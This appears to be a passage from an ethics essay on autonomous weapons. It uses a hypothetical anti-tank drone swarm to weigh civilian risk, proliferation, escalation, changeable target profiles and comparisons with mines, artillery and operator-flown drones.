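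Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, warns against judging a weapon's reliability from the machine alone, because where a commander chooses to use it can matter more than its software.

The original swarm clearly fails the requirement to make the risk as low as feasible, because its integrator could have added tests and a recall signal. Even the improved swarm fails wherever an operator could check the strikes in time, since that check would lower the risk further. So although Simpson and Müller reject the idea that a human decision is always owed, their standard often leads to the same practical advice as Asaro's.

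#### Drivers who gain nothing

The main objection to tolerating any error is that it is unfair to drivers in the search area, who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the swarm, while the attacker's soldiers become safer. On this view, nobody should make one group safer by endangering another in this way, so the only acceptable number of wrong strikes is zero. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars and the other animals get run over without ever getting a ride.

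They reply that the objection uses the wrong baseline. The drivers are already living in a war, so we should compare the swarm with the same war fought by people. A dam might burst and drown the villagers below it, but they still benefit from it if floods would have drowned more of them without it. Similarly, civilians gain if autonomous weapons reduce the danger to them, even though the attacker's soldiers gain more.

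This argument works only if the swarm replaces a more dangerous attack. A commander who would otherwise shell the roads may well reduce the risk to drivers by launching the improved swarm. But the main reason to want the swarm is that it can attack despite jamming. If jamming would otherwise have prevented any attack on these tanks, launching the swarm adds risk without removing any. And if autonomy lets a force attack ten times as often, each attack must carry a tenth of the risk to keep the total danger to civilians the same.

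Still, the drivers can sometimes gain from the attack. If the ten tanks are about to shell a town, its residents benefit from the launch, and some of the drivers may live there. In occupied territory, many of the drivers may be the attacker's own citizens. The commander has to ask which civilians the attack protects and which it endangers, because they may not be the same people.

### The duty to spare one's own troops

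A commander shouldn't expose soldiers to danger without good reason, and so should send a machine if it can do the job as well and as lawfully. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2022) goes further, arguing that states must deploy autonomous weapons once these follow the laws of war as well, on average, as operator-flown drones do. Fewer soldiers would then suffer the psychological harm and guilt of making life-and-death decisions. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, likewise warns in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions would probably put more lives at risk.

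The duty to protect one's own soldiers is real, but operator-flown drones already fulfil most of it. Replacing missile-armed infantry who stalk tanks saves many more soldiers than replacing drone pilots several kilometres away. Replacing the pilots would still save some, because an enemy can trace those near the front by their radio signals, and at Ukrainian staffing levels twelve munitions need about twelve people.

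The argument that swarms spare pilots guilt is less convincing. A pilot's guilt over killing a farmer would be a response to a real death, and it might make the pilot more careful next time. Using a swarm so that nobody sees the farmer removes that guilt without protecting the farmer.

There is also a limit on what a force may do to protect its soldiers. Some military ethicists argue that a state may put its soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians on the other side. Simpson and Müller reject this, as do several philosophers they cite. In their view, the duty to protect troops can be a reason to choose one weapon over another that is equally safe for civilians, but it can't excuse a high false-positive rate.

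### Effects beyond one launch

A single launch might be justified and still contribute to something worse. The three usual fears are that the weapons will spread, escalate conflicts, and be used against other targets. People assert each of these more confidently than the evidence warrants.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that they could spread. Sparrow argued in 2007 that once one state can deploy weapons that need no human oversight, every other state has a powerful incentive to follow. Asaro adds that such weapons could reach armed groups. Neither documents a case of an autonomous anti-tank swarm spreading this way, and no such swarm is publicly known to exist. The best evidence is of parts spreading, such as the American computers that ended up in Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia.

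Rifles and landmines have spread widely without software, but autonomy can make weapons spread more easily because software costs almost nothing to copy and replaces trained pilots, whom an armed group may find harder to get than drones. Autonomy also removes people who could refuse an order. If a weapon needs few soldiers, it is harder for soldiers to stop an unjust war by refusing to fight, which Simpson and Müller treat as a serious question that their argument leaves open.

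On the other hand, a cheap weapon against tanks might help a small country deter an invasion. Treaties can also slow the spread of a weapon. Asaro points out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions made these weapons harder to sell profitably and to use without repercussions, though the bans didn't end their use.

Asaro fears that autonomous weapons could start or escalate a conflict without any political leader deciding to. He compares this to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones index. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* similarly lists failures "cascading at machine speed" among the concerns behind calls for a ban. The crash is only an analogy, however, and doesn't show that weapons have behaved this way.

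A commander has to launch the example swarm, so it can't start a war by itself. The danger is that nobody can stop it after launch. If the two sides announce a ceasefire five minutes later, the munitions could keep destroying tanks for another 25 minutes, and the other side might not believe this was unintended. Near a border, a 500-metre navigation error could lead to a strike in a neutral country.

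Artillery can also break a ceasefire or hit the wrong side of a border, but gunners can stop firing, and the last shells land within about a minute. The stock-market comparison would fit much better if both sides let software launch their swarms in response to an attack, because each launch could then trigger the next before anyone had time to ask what was happening.

Much of the case for the swarm depends on its hunting only tanks, but that limit is a setting someone can change. Canning's own proposal included a "Dial-a-Level" control that would let the same machine switch from attacking weapons autonomously to attacking people with an operator in charge.

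Simpson and Müller move similarly, within a single paragraph, from suggesting that robots could patrol Ukraine's eastern border for Russian armour to suggesting that they could hunt Islamic State pick-up trucks that carry mounted machine guns. Many civilians also drive pick-ups. Suppose the example area holds ten armed pick-ups instead of ten tanks, and 40 of the 200 civilian vehicles are also pick-ups. If the software mistakes 30% of the civilian pick-ups and 5% of the other civilian vehicles for armed pick-ups, it wrongly declares 20 civilian vehicles to be targets. At a 90% detection rate, about eight of the twelve strikes hit civilian vehicles, up from six in the tank example.

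Pressure to make such changes is normal in war. The RAF soon needed its tank-hunting Brimstone missile to hit other targets too, though it responded by letting a person guide the missile. A force that faces jamming or has fewer scruples might change only the target profile, without adding human guidance.

Changing a swarm's target profile from tanks to buses affects every munition that receives the new profile, and the commander who launches them may not know that anyone has changed it. A drone pilot can also switch from tanks to buses, but has to do so with each strike and can refuse every time. A state could require the launch controls to display the current profile and restrict who may alter it. That would prevent careless changes, but the state could still change the profile deliberately.

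### Four weapons in the same area

Suppose the commander could attack the ten tanks with anti-tank mines, an artillery barrage, operator-flown drones or the swarm from the original example. Each would endanger the 200 civilian vehicles in a different way.

Soldiers would lay mines on the roads the tanks are likely to use and could warn people about them, but a passing bus might still set one off.

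Covering all 60 square kilometres with artillery would be absurd. If each shell endangers people within 50 metres, covering the area once would take over 7,600 shells. A gun crew would instead fire where observers had seen tanks. Drone operators would look at each vehicle before attacking it, and would sometimes misidentify it.

| Moral objection | Example swarm | Anti-tank mines | Artillery barrage | Operator-flown drones |
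|---|---|---|---|---|
| It kills tank crews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It endangers civilians who never agreed to the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It could spread to armed groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody judges the particular vehicle | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
| Nobody can stop it in time | For up to 30 minutes | Only by clearing the mines | For about a minute after firing stops | Only in the last seconds, or if the link fails |
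| It stays dangerous afterwards | If a munition fails to disarm | Yes, sometimes for years | If shells fail to explode | If a drone fails to explode |
| It searches a wide area for anything that fits a description | Yes | No | No | No, a person does the searching |
| One fault in recognition can misdirect every munition | Yes | No | No | No, unless operators rely on the same software |
| Changing a setting can give it a new class of victims | Yes | No | No | No |

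The objections about crews, unconsenting civilians and spread apply to all four weapons. A pacifist can consistently raise them against the swarm, but someone who accepts artillery can't treat them as decisive against autonomy. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus similarly thinks that some of the best-known ethical arguments fail to show that autonomous weapons differ morally from older ones. Like the swarm, mines and most barrages kill without a human judgement about each victim, which Asaro considers the central wrong.

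Unlike mines and shells, a swarm can seek out and attack civilian vehicles that resemble its target. A farmer ploughing five kilometres from the nearest tank is safe from mines on the tanks' roads and from shells aimed at the tanks, but a swarm may fly to the field, examine the tractor and attack it. The farmer can't avoid this by staying away from the fighting, and doesn't know which features of the tractor make it look like a tank. If the software tends to mistake that model of tractor for a tank, everyone who drives one faces the same danger on every launch.

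The farmer's position also shows when autonomy might be the better choice. With a working radio link, operator-flown drones could destroy the tanks at less risk to the farmer, so there would be little moral reason to use the swarm. But if the link were jammed and the commander would otherwise shell a wood beside a village, a well-tested swarm confined to that wood might kill fewer villagers. Anyone who rejected the swarm only because no person had approved each strike would have to justify the shelling to the villagers.
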